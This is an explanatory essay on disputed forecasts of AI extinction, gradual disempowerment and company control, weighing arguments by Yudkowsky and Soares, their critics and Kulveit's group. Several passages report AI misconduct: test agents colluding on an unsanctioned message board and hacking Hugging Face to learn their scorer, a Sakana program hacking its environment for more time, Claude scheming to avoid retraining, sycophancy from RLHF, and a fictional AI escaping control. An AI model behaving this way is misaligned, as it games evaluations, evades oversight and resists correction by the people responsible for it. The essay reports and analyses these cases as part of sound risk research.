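# Extinction, disempowerment or company control: what experts forecast for advanced AI, and how an outsider can weigh their disagreement

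## The outcomes in dispute and what a stated probability means

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what will happen if machines match and later outdo people at most intellectual work. Some expect everyone to die. Some expect people to survive but have no say in their future, or to live under a few companies that control the machines. Others expect large changes like those that earlier technologies brought.

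Leading figures in AI disagree about the risk of extinction. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading AI developers, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work that underlies today's systems, also signed it. Yann LeCun, who shared that award with them, puts the risk at effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts. Bengio told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "nobody has a crystal ball" and that the scenarios that divide researchers run from fantastically good to human extinction (transcript on openparliament.ca).

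### The terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is, loosely, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person. The field has not agreed on anything more precise. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes one of the more exact definitions, which requires the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It gives equal weight to ten broad abilities, drawn from the theory behind human intelligence tests, and counts a score of 100% as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since replaced both. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a somewhat higher bar, *transformative AI*, meaning machines that perform every economically valuable task better than people.

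Whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition chosen. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the systems of 2025 fail the well-educated-adult test, which requires parity across the whole range of abilities, because their abilities were very uneven. A looser definition might pass the same systems. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the test altogether, arguing that human thinking is not general. Growiec and Prettner cite writers who hold that AGI is already here. For those writers, the condition in a forecast that begins "once AGI exists" has already been met.

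*Superintelligence* usually means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a 2026 conference paper by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, also records a stronger usage, in which AI surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and a system that pursues something else is *misaligned*. Growiec and Prettner use a stricter definition, under which an AI's goals must fit the long-run flourishing of humankind. A system that faithfully carries out a would-be dictator's plans is aligned under the first definition but badly misaligned under theirs.

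*Extinction* is the death of every human being. *Disempowerment* is the permanent loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, whether or not people survive. Many writers call both existential risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a disaster as catastrophic if it strikes about a tenth of the world's population, and as existential if humanity could never regain its full potential afterward. A totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove is existential on that definition, even if most people live through it.

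The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by Bengio, provides a fairly standard definition of *loss of control*: one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition and adds that even an irreversible loss will not always end in extinction, since people might survive but remain permanently marginal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption could make people lose control even if no AI gains it. *AI takeover* is the narrower event in which AI systems seize decisive power against human wishes, although Growiec and Prettner also use the phrase for cases where people voluntarily hand over their decisions to keep up with competitors.

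*P(doom)* is the informal name for a person's probability that AI leads to extinction or something comparably bad. There are no past cases to calculate it from, and Grey and Segerie note that there is no standard method either, so each figure is one person's judgment. The term's meaning can also change within a single paper. Growiec and Prettner first say p(doom) typically means the probability of human extinction within the 21st century, but some pages later they use it for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

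### Five outcomes

| Outcome | Who holds power | Do people live? | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid extinction | A misaligned superintelligence | No | Developers build superintelligence before they know how to align it, and it defeats any attempt to stop it |
| Gradual loss of power | AI systems throughout the economy, culture and the state, with no single ruler | Yes at first; after that it is unclear | AI does most work better and more cheaply, and competition pushes institutions to hand it their decisions |
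| Survival under machine rule ("pets") | AI systems | Yes, on terms they cannot change | AI gains lasting control and has some reason to keep people alive |
| Successful transition under company control | The leaders of one or a few firms | Yes | The firms' AI obeys them, they pull far ahead, and no government or public takes the controls |
| AI as an ordinary technology | Governments, firms and voters, much as now | Yes | AI advances or spreads slowly enough for institutions to adapt |

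One outcome in the table can be followed by another. A company might hold control for some years and then lose it to its own systems. A gradual loss of power might stop at "pets" or continue until the machine economy has no room for people. Grey and Segerie retell a story of gradual loss in which automated firms come to trade only with each other because human suppliers respond too slowly. They leave open whether it ends in a sudden collapse or a long decline. A forecaster who gives a probability for one row therefore has to say whether it covers the first outcome to occur or the final one.

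### Three doctrines

Amadori and colleagues sort published expert views into three doctrines. Under the *dominance doctrine*, the first actor to build superintelligence would gain a lead so large that it could easily disarm every rival. AI would take over AI research, so even a small lead would grow. The leader would then use its AI to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, or defences that cancel nuclear deterrence.

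Under the *extinction doctrine*, nearly all of this about speed and power is true, but no one will know how to control the system in time, so whoever builds it first loses control along with everybody else. Under the *replacement doctrine*, AI will do some or most of the work that people do now, while separate states, markets and property continue to exist.

Most of the disagreement comes from two cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger one. The first is whether AI will soon be powerful enough to overturn the existing order, and the second is whether its operators could keep such AI under control. People who expect dominance answer yes to both, those who expect extinction answer yes and then no, and those who expect replacement answer no to the first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly attributes disagreement about loss of control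 to different views on how capable AI will become, how it will tend to behave, and how people will deploy it.

Amadori and colleagues group rapid extinction, gradual loss of power and "pets" under the extinction doctrine. They concede that the name is not strictly accurate, and they include permanent subjugation because they regard it as similar to extinction in size and finality. That may be reasonable for policy, but readers cannot tell from the label whether people survive.

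Company control falls mostly under dominance, but the fit is imperfect because the racing actors in the paper are mainly countries. Private actors appear in what it calls "snap coups", in which whoever controls the superintelligence, perhaps an engineer who planted a back door, overthrows the existing authorities. A slower version, in which the owners of AI no longer need anyone's labour and ordinary people lose their bargaining power, appears under replacement. The replacement doctrine includes forecasts of almost complete unemployment and, at its cautious end, the view that AI is an ordinary technology.

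The scheme works better for classifying statements than for classifying people. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, appears under all three headings. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and the paper cites one of his essays to support its account of dominance and another as an example of replacement. The paper acknowledges that many experts hedge. Its writers also have a side in the dispute, since two work at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, and two at Conjecture, a London AI company. They worked from published statements and did not tally experts' views, so the paper can't show how many experts hold each doctrine.

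### Why two numbers may not be comparable

Suppose one expert says 10% and another says 25%. Before anyone can call that a disagreement, four things have to match.

Probabilities that look comparable may refer to different events. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, said on a podcast that there was perhaps a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. Al-Sibai's report was titled *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*. The title gave only the top of his range and used "apocalypse" for a takeover that some people could survive. Lists of p(doom) figures can also mix different events. Amadori and colleagues present theirs as estimates of extinction from losing control of superintelligence, but they note that Amodei's entry includes intentional misuse, which requires no loss of control.

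The deadline also matters, and Grey and Segerie complain that many experts never give one. A 2023 survey of AI researchers included a widely quoted question about AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no year specified. Some respondents may have had the next thirty years in mind, and others the next thousand.

A stated probability may also be a *conditional probability*, the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. Growiec and Prettner distinguish p(doom) from p(doom|TAI), the probability of doom given that transformative AI arrives. Someone who thinks AGI would very probably kill everyone, but that nobody will manage to build it, can honestly report a high conditional probability and a low overall one.

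The policy response is the easiest to overlook. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for this century already assumes that humanity will put significant effort into reducing the risk, and judges that the figure would probably be far higher without that effort. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard where the organisers asked the audience the researchers' question, but added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". The median answer was about ten times the researchers'. It is unclear how much of the difference came from the parenthesis, because the audience had also chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later, when AI was considerably more capable.

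### One view, several numbers

In an invented example, a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that someone builds AGI this century, a 25% chance that people lose control of it if it is built, and a 50% chance that everyone dies if they lose control. To keep the sums simple, we assume that each event would fall within the century and that AI can cause extinction only by this route.

| Question | Calculation | Her answer |
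|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause human extinction this century? | 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.50 | 10% |
| Will people lose control of AI this century? | 0.80 × 0.25 | 20% |
| If someone builds AGI this century, will people lose control of it? | Stated directly | 25% |

A journalist could accurately report any of the three figures as her p(doom). Changing the other two assumptions produces more figures, even though her beliefs stay the same. If she puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, and expects the rest to follow quickly, her figure for extinction by 2050 is 5%. If her 25% assumes a serious safety effort, and she would say 50% without one, then her figures for the century without that effort are 40% for loss of control and 20% for extinction.

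The reverse also happens: people who report the same number can hold quite different views. Growiec and Prettner set out the future as a tree with four branchings. Transformative AI arrives with probability *p*₁. Given that, AI takes over the important decisions with probability *p*₂. Given that, its goals are misaligned from the start with probability *p*₃. If they are aligned at first, there is still a probability *p*₄ that the AI is not *corrigible*, meaning that it will not let its goals be corrected when they later turn out to be wrong. Doom can come by either of the last two routes:

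p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Someone who knows nothing and assigns one half to every input gets a p(doom) of 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%. Someone certain that transformative AI will arrive, but fairly confident that people will keep control of it, might assign 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, and gets 0.09 + 0.105, or about 20%. (Both sets of inputs are the economists' illustrations.) The first person sees a 50% chance that transformative AI never arrives in the period, while the second sees no chance of that and a 70% chance of a world that has such AI and still runs on human decisions. They would want different laws and investments, even though their p(doom) figures are nearly the same.

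It also hides what the remaining probability covers. The invented forecaster's 20% for loss of control leaves 80%, which can still include bad outcomes. Of that, 20 points are for a century without AGI, and 60 are for a century in which people build AGI and keep control of it. Her three beliefs don't specify which people. They could be voters and their governments, or the directors of one company. Growiec and Prettner's tree has the same gap because, as they say, it leaves out deliberate misuse by humans. Permanent rule by a small group using obedient machines would fall on one of the tree's branches without doom, but Grey and Segerie would call it an existential catastrophe.

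## The argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone

The best-known case for rapid extinction is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They argue that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's, every person on Earth will die. They do not say this of any existing system, and they give no date. People who expect AI to remain an ordinary technology doubt that anyone will build such a machine soon. Even sympathetic readers tend to soften the thesis. In a *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong, one reviewer accepts all of it but would put "probably" before "dies".

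The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers train AI systems; they do not design them line by line, so they cannot read off what a system will do.
2. Training rewards good behaviour, but it does not fix the goals a system will pursue once it is far more capable.
3. Nearly any goal gives a system reason to gain resources and to prevent interference.
4. In a conflict, a much more capable system would defeat humanity.
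5. People would then die, as a side effect of what the system does or because it treats them as a threat.

### What training leaves open

Hardly anyone disputes the premise about training. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive structure, and an algorithm adjusts them over trillions of words of text until the model performs well. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will shape its behaviour. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a model, could in principle overturn this empirical premise, but they are a long way from doing so. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher who has written a defence of the book, cites a prediction market that gave a 21% chance of anyone fully interpreting GPT-2, a small model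 from 2019, by 2028.

Some people object to talk of an AI having goals. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls that his main objection in early 2025 was that AI would need wants in order to want to kill us. He now counts this among the beginner's arguments that have had standard answers for years. Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" only to describe a pattern of behaviour. They say the chess program Stockfish wants to win because it defends its pieces, sets traps and usually wins, whatever does or doesn't go on inside it.

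The book argues that a system trained to be helpful would end up with other goals, and its main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet it produced people who crave ice cream and use contraception. The book's online supplement, in a passage Harms quotes, gives the example of a robot trained to paint a barn red. The robot may come to care about red barns, or about smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks. All of these goals produce a red barn in training, and they lead to different behaviour only later, when the robot has more options. A small experiment shows how this can happen. Researchers trained a neural network to find cheese in mazes and always put the cheese near the top right. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network went straight past it to the top right corner.

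Commercial chatbots provide some evidence too. Developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to give answers that the second rates highly. Harms says this process taught OpenAI's GPT-4o to flatter users, because people had approved of flattery. He also cites antisocial behaviour by Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot, and by xAI's Grok.

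Critics reply that evolution is a poor guide to engineering. Kraus points out that nobody supervised natural selection, whereas a developer can pause training, examine the model, devise difficult test cases and change course. Harms agrees that this difference is important and gives some hope. But he worries that designers would have to prepare a system for technologies that do not exist yet, much as evolution would have had to prepare humans for condoms. He also doubts that the companies are trying very hard.

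The evidence so far supports the claim that training can produce drives nobody intended, such as a chatbot's drive to flatter users. There is much less evidence about whether such drives would be lethal in a more capable system, for instance whether it would sacrifice humanity for flattery.

### From almost any goal to a bid for power

The step from odd goals to dangerous ones is called *instrumental convergence*. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will do better if it keeps running and has more resources, and if nobody can change its goals. *The Selfish Machine* contrasts this argument with the objection that the desire for dominance is a product of natural selection, so expecting it in a machine is anthropomorphism. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and others answer that a machine doesn't need this desire to be dangerous, only a goal and enough intelligence to see what would help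 achieve it.

This premise is closer to logic than the others, but whether real systems pursue their goals so relentlessly is an empirical question. Most people have goals and do not try to conquer the Earth, which is one reason the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks even a somewhat misaligned AI would probably not be catastrophic. Harms, replying to the blogger's review, says training may itself teach systems to seek power, since in most training tasks a system that loses time or computing power is more likely to fail. He thinks unambitious systems may be possible and researches how to build them, but he expects companies to want agents that are as effective as possible.

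The best evidence so far on this point comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

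This looks much like a small-scale version of the premise, because the agents pursued a modest goal by breaking into somebody else's computers. But they were in a test of hacking, which makes the hacking less surprising, and METR does not describe them trying to gain lasting power.

### Whether humanity would lose

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans fighting a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Computer chips switch far faster than neurons fire, so a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. It could copy itself in minutes, and it might use science that people have not discovered. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that we would be in trouble even without superintelligence if many AI systems with roughly human skill at research and planning coordinated against us.

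One objection is that intelligence is not power. Bentham's Bulldog argues that John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived, could not have taken over the world, especially as a mind without a body. Harms agrees that humans conquered the Earth with ambition, teamwork, capital and labour as well as intelligence, but he sees no reason why a capable AI would lack these, since it could earn money, operate machines and find people to work for it.

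The usual extinction scenario involves an engineered disease. Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks its proponents underestimate how hard the biology is. In a CNN report that Scripps News carried in 2026, he compared engineering a disease to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece brings down the whole thing. If a good design were enough, he said, drug development would be easy. He added that the designs of some chemical weapons are already public, and that laws and supply controls do an excellent job of keeping those weapons rare.

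In the same report, Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, replied that scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run, so a cleverer system might trick a scientist into doing the work. Soares also replied, suggesting that an AI could use an automated laboratory. Kraus summarises the book's more general reply, that a superintelligence would learn more from existing data, rely on simulation, design for a wide margin of error, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories.

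None of these replies shows that the biology would work, but they do weaken Xing's appeal to drug design, because the argument assumes a superintelligence and drug companies do not have one. His point is stronger as an argument about time. A system that needs many physical experiments, suppliers and helpers also needs months or years, and somebody might notice during that time. His point therefore counts most against a sudden, secret attack, and less against an attack by a system that people trust and have already given laboratories to run.

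Nuclear weapons raise a similar problem. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet and that their engineers work to far stricter standards than ordinary software firms. Soares replied that he worries about an AI that can start from almost nothing and develop better weapons than ours, not one that needs ours.

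Kraus points out that people can also prepare. They can guard the files that contain a model, tighten security at laboratories, and have cheaper AI systems monitor the expensive ones. By the time a superintelligence exists, there may be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which could help stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to collude with it, or at least not to side with us, because nobody will know how to align them either. That reply works only if alignment is as hard as they think, so their claim that humanity would lose depends partly on their claim about training.

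In this argument, an AI that defeated humanity would not have to hate anyone to kill everyone. Soares told Clearer Thinking, a podcast, that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". An AI that covered the land with power plants and computers would leave little room for farms. People might also try to switch it off, which would give it a reason to act against them sooner. The online *Resources for Chapter 5* adds that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so an AI would not keep them for their usefulness. Whether it might spare them for some other reason is a separate dispute.

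### Only one attempt

Much of Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence depends on a claim that is not among the five premises, that people get no second try. Steven Adler, in a review also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains this with Mars landings. Engineers on Earth can only approximate Martian conditions, so the first full test is the mission itself, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because they had not anticipated everything. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that aligning a superintelligence is similar, because any AI that developers can safely test is by definition too weak to kill everyone, and the methods that worked on it may fail on the first AI that is strong enough.

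Kraus doubts the break would be so sharp. Developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. If capability rises in small steps, each generation faces a problem only slightly harder than the last. He suspects the authors assume a sudden jump, like the one from chimpanzee to human intelligence.

The authors answer that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust. Harms adds that checking most of its work would not be enough. If you hire a contractor you distrust to write a bank's software and verify 90% of the code, the bank's money is still not safe.

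The philosopher William MacAskill presses the point further in a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post defending the book. MIRI holds that today's safety research is insufficient rather than irrelevant. He asks how anyone can be so sure of that, when the research will include years of help from increasingly capable AI and perhaps extra time gained through other precautions. The question is fair, and the replies don't really answer it. They give good reasons to think the work might fail, but they don't show that it almost certainly will, which the book's title requires.

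### The charge that nobody could refute it

Khlaaf also objects that the argument is unfalsifiable. She told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made the same charge in the title of their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* includes in its list of critiques.

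Nobody can fully test the thesis without building a superintelligence, which would kill everyone if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. The subject causes this problem more than their argument does, because the opposite claim, that a superintelligence would be safe, is just as hard to test beforehand.

The argument's premises, however, ought to imply something about systems that already exist. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if ordinary training led to catastrophic misalignment, some of the reasoning that many models write out before answering should already contain serious thoughts of takeover. He says it does not. Harms replies that he wouldn't expect it yet, because training doesn't reward such thoughts and current models understand little about their own situation. He does expect smaller attempts to gain power or avoid correction, and he cites two. A research program from the Japanese company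 Sakana hacked its own environment to get more time to work, and Anthropic's Claude schemed to avoid training that conflicted with its values.

This makes the theory testable. If agents became far more capable and such behaviour faded away, Harms would have to explain why. But he also holds that existing models look friendly mainly because they are too weak to do real harm, and on that view their good behaviour is hardly evidence. Khlaaf has a point here, because if bad behaviour counts as evidence for a theory, good behaviour has to count at least a little against it.

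### A critic's 2.6%

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the danger is real and thinks the world should do much more about it, but he puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He reaches this figure by listing five things that could prevent that outcome and estimating the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have failed.

| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails |
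|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align them | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods arrive in time | 70% | 30% |
| Near-misses alarm people into shutting AI down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%.

Harms calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky's name for making an event look improbable by dividing it into many steps and giving each a moderate probability. To show that dividing can also make an event look too probable, he supposes that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence each year. That gives a 63% chance of death over a century, although nobody has learned anything about any of those years. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated this objection. He says that he conditioned each step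 on the failure of the others, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all.

Harms's detailed objections are stronger. The third row applies only if the ordinary training in the second row has failed, but some of the third row's better methods, such as shaping a model's drives through reinforcement learning, are part of that training. The near-miss scenario requires an AI to do something frightening, people to notice, governments to unite against it, their effort to succeed, and a lasting ban to follow. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about 33%, not 60%. Bentham's Bulldog cites Chernobyl as a precedent for a shutdown, but countries went on running and building nuclear plants. Harms thinks governments would be more likely to take over the research and race each other.

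Corrections like this change the total a lot. If each of the three middle safeguards is 20 percentage points less likely to work, the total rises from 2.6% to about 11%. All three estimates could easily be too high together, because if ordinary training fails, alignment is probably hard in general.

The figure also rests on different assumptions from the book's claim, which is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence with present methods. That condition rules out two of his rows, the one in which nobody builds it and the one in which better methods arrive. If we also leave out a shutdown after near-misses, the remaining two rows give 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. This is a rough estimate, since he chose the 80% for worlds where everything else had failed. Yudkowsky avoids giving a figure of his own, but Harms guesses that it is about 99% on much the same assumption. The two figures still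 differ sharply, but by a factor of about four rather than nearly forty.

Bentham's Bulldog quotes MacAskill with approval, but MacAskill's view is separate. In his comment, MacAskill calls the risk of AI takeover "high, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)" and says he gave a range of 1–10% on a podcast. The figure of about 5% in the same discussion is another commenter's guess at his view. MacAskill was disappointed by the book's arguments and objects to its strategy of relying entirely on a global halt. He prefers pursuing many partial measures at once, including ways of slowing AI development at the critical stage.

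### Predicting defeat without predicting the moves

People who first hear the argument usually ask how the AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky answers that he can't know. Someone playing a much stronger chess program can be confident of losing without being able to predict any of its moves. If they could predict the moves, they would play as well as the program. He also imagines sending the design of an air conditioner back to the 11th century. Craftsmen might be able to build it, but they would still be astonished when cold air came out, because they wouldn't know the law of nature it uses.

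The analogy explains how someone can confidently forecast an outcome without knowing the details, but it does not show that the confidence is justified here. We expect to lose to a chess program because they have beaten people in many games, under fixed rules and from an equal start. There is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence, and the start would not be equal. A chess program with only a king and a pawn or two loses to an ordinary club player with a full set of pieces. Xing and the others dispute whether an AI could turn a weak starting position into a winning one.

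Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their argument with a three-chapter story. An AI called Sable escapes its developers' control, starts a pandemic and eventually takes over the world with technology that nobody had foreseen. Any particular story is less probable than the general claim that some route exists, and it gives critics something specific to challenge. Kraus objects that Sable's makers do almost no safety testing, that its world has no meaningful AI regulation, and that nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague.

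Leaving out the details also has drawbacks. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* criticizes the book for offering "a completely abstract argument" instead of the hoped-for thorough account of how AI systems work and why safety methods may fail. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains of premises that the authors never fully explain. Xing calls the appeal to an unfathomable intelligence "handwaving". He doesn't mind it in conversation, but he thinks legislators need a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences, since a route to extinction is hard to regulate if nobody will describe it.

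MIRI has chosen to be blunt anyway. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, it believes the public is tired of cautious messages and may respond to a clear one, while more moderate campaigners fear losing the academics, companies and officials they need. The book has reached some outsiders, including Gowers, who had put off reading it but then finished it within a day. He thought it was better than the reviews had led him to expect, though he remains very unsure how worried to be.

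Harms would probably approve of that reaction. He shares Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism, but says it comes from years of looking for solutions and not finding them, which a short book for the general public can't convey. He thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as they are is making an error.

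## The argument that people would lose power gradually

People could lose control of their future by gradually handing their work and decisions to AI, even if no AI attacks them. The best-known case for this is *Gradual Disempowerment*, which six researchers released in January 2025. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) presented a shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at a machine-learning conference that year. They think the loss would be worldwide and permanent, and that it could plausibly end in extinction because people need a lot of resources to live well and would no longer be able to insist on getting them.

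### Why institutions serve people

Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because people control them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people. A company needs workers and customers. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and enough consent to avoid a revolt. A newspaper or a political movement needs people's attention. This dependence gives even a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects some reason to keep them fit for work.

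Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would remove institutions' need for people. If machines do the work, run the offices and produce most of the culture, institutions can thrive while people do badly. Elections and shops might continue, but consumers without wages would have little to spend, and voters would have fewer ways to punish a government that ignores them if going on strike harmed nobody.

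Competition makes the process hard to stop, because a firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions is slower than one that doesn't. Growiec and Prettner think this pressure may be strongest in war, where armies already use AI to identify targets.

The strength of the pressure depends on how much a group weakens itself against rivals by keeping people in charge. Suppose two rival groups each start with people in charge. One tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, and the other gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. Defenders of the argument expect the first group to win and its people to lose their say along the way. Sceptics answer that a well-aligned AI could compete just as hard for the second group and still let its people decide how to use what it gains, so the extra condition would put the group at almost no disadvantage. Much of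 the dispute is about whether the disadvantage is permanent or would end once people solved alignment.

Culture matters because it shapes what people demand of companies and governments. In the past, a belief system that made its followers unproductive, or killed them, tended to disappear. Once nobody's work is necessary, a society could adopt beliefs that are terrible for people and still grow richer. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed critique of the paper, accepts this point. *Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further, arguing that the whole spiral starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It claims that social media algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but it cites only one work from 2014 in support, which is thin evidence.

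People could start losing power well before machines replace anyone completely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, a growing share of important work will match what people want less and less, even while people are still nominally doing it.

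### A state that lives on AI firms

These pressures could add up. Suppose a government raises 100 billion a year, mostly from taxes on wages and on what wage earners buy. AI then takes over most work, and the economy grows enormously.

| | Before AI does most work | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from workers | 80 billion | 15 billion |
| Revenue from AI firms and other companies | 20 billion | 285 billion |
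| Extra tax that eventually comes back from a 5 billion school programme | 6 billion | 0.5 billion |
| Share of revenue that a general strike would stop | 80% | 5% |

Before the change, even a finance minister who doesn't care about children funds schools, because they more than pay for themselves. Afterwards the government is three times as rich and could easily afford schools, but it would recover only a tenth of their cost. It also has less reason to negotiate with strikers. Companies now supply 95% of its revenue, so it is risky to refuse their requests for cheap electricity or for farmland to build data centres on, especially if they can move to a neighbouring country. People with less money then have less influence over the media and politicians, and they start the next dispute from a weaker position.

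In the case shown in the table, the government could still keep the schools open. Voters could demand them, and ministers might think education worthwhile for its own sake. But the government has lost the financial motive that used to keep schools open even when voters were inattentive and ministers were selfish.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this with the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that gets most of its revenue from oil has little financial reason to educate its people or to build roads that don't lead to a port. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine expect the "intelligence curse" to be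 stronger, because oil eventually runs out and needs people to pump it, whereas AI would keep improving and could replace officials and soldiers as well.

The comparison is useful, but oil states have turned out very differently from each other. Drago and Laine cite research on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. Deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway did better still, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Most published studies find that resource wealth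 damages politics, but some credible ones find no effect, or one that appears only under certain conditions.

The resource curse supports the claim that a government's incentives change when it stops needing its people's taxes, but it doesn't show that the government will then abandon them. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and Drago and Laine think this is why it escaped the curse. In some Gulf monarchies the threat of revolt seems to have pushed rulers into building welfare states, but Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones. If they are right, countries would need strong institutions before the money from AI arrives. *Token Taxes* similarly recommends that governments pass a tax on AI use early, while they still have a reason to look after their citizens.

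### Why obedient machines might not prevent it

The AI systems in the example all follow instructions. The firms' owners asked theirs to maximise profit, and the minister asked the ministry's to raise revenue. Similarly, drivers have almost perfect control of their cars and still end up in traffic jams. Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that ordinary competition leads to a race to the bottom even if your personal AI is perfectly aligned with you.

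*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes this, arguing that the convincing versions of the story either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power, in which case humanity as a whole has not lost control. Kulveit replied in the comments that people could still lose power to AI that is aligned in the ordinary sense. The problem disappears only if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity would want after careful reflection, and that definition assumes the problem is already solved.

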